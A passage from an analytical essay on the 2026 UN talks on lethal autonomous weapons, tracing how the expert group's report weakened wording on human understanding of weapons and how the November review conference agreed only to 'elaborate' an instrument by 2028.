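On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced the last of these drafts. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had amended paragraph 39 because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The amended paragraph would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". The group kept this change in the report it adopted. When he presented the report the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood" in different circumstances.

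The chair had a point, since a state cannot guarantee what an officer learns from a course. But the change matters a great deal in the truck example. Anyone who opened the annex could understand how the munition performs in towns, so the munition "can be understood", and the army arguably complied even though its commander had the wrong figure. The group's change resembles a move from the awareness reading of the tracing condition to the weaker capacity reading.

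The July draft had required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept terms in paragraph 39 as agreed legal language. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version refers to none of the four requirements and also leaves out design and development, and ethical considerations. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

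Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that people need predictability and reliability to understand a weapon's effects adequately. The town figure is about reliability, so dropping the word makes it easier for a state to overlook the figure. Dropping "design and development" affects the programmer's half of the programmer–commander case. The December draft required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing a weapon. Without that requirement, developers have less reason to think the text concerns them, although it still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

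The final report's description of an autonomous weapon would nevertheless cover the munition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the description covers a weapon that itself selects which objects to attack within a category such as military vehicles. He contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves.

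Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. The delegate added that states should not read the report as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A contractor could disclose its system's error rate in towns without revealing any of these, but one unwilling to share anything might call its test results proprietary too.

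### What governments and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but called for additional prohibitions, including one on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might start using them.

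Another rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective when it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to lose its military status.

Unlike a training requirement, these prohibitions reduce how much a commander has to understand. If the munition could attack only tanks, he would still need to know its error rate, but he would not have to judge whether a lorry that carried ammunition on Monday is carrying vegetables on Tuesday. The rule does not make anyone better informed or more answerable, and the programmer–commander case can still occur if the classifier mistakes civilian lorries for tanks. Even so, the rule might save more lives in the town than a better manual would.

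Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, had counted just over 40 at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. When the chair presented the report, Austria argued that negotiations were needed to provide legal clarity, since many different national interpretations could undermine international law, and that the technology was moving too fast for more open-ended discussion. Its delegate also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

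The truck example partly supports Austria's argument about national interpretations. A coalition commander may launch a munition that another country tested, under that country's interpretation of adequate training. A common rule could require countries to supply the test results with the weapon.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. In the same United Nations meeting, its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that such weapons could significantly reduce harm in war. He agreed that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States has taken a similar position on existing law. In a 2018 working paper, it told the expert group that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate.

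More accurate weapons would mean fewer mistakes, and in the desert the munition may well be better than a tired gunner. But a commander can take advantage of a weapon's accuracy only if he knows where it is accurate. Leaving the method of control to each state would be reasonable if states could show that their methods get this information to commanders, but Russia's position doesn't require them to show this.

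### The November 2026 review conference

Before the conference opened in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on an instrument. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025, had also called for work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Anews reported that in October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

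The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, however, so a single country can block a proposal. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties settled on weaker wording. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

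Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Brazil's ambassador said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Most of the public argument was about whether the rules should bind states. A binding rule would give other governments firmer grounds to complain if an army ignored it, and might make ministries take training more seriously. But if negotiators carry over the September wording, a treaty would still oblige states only to make sure that someone could understand the weapon. A non-binding instrument would protect the people in the trucks better if it required the officer authorising a launch to know the weapon's tested error rate for that setting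 and to sign for it, provided that armies followed it. The group has until 2028 to consider such a rule. In the meantime, whether a commander is told the weapon's error rate in towns depends largely on his own government's procedures.
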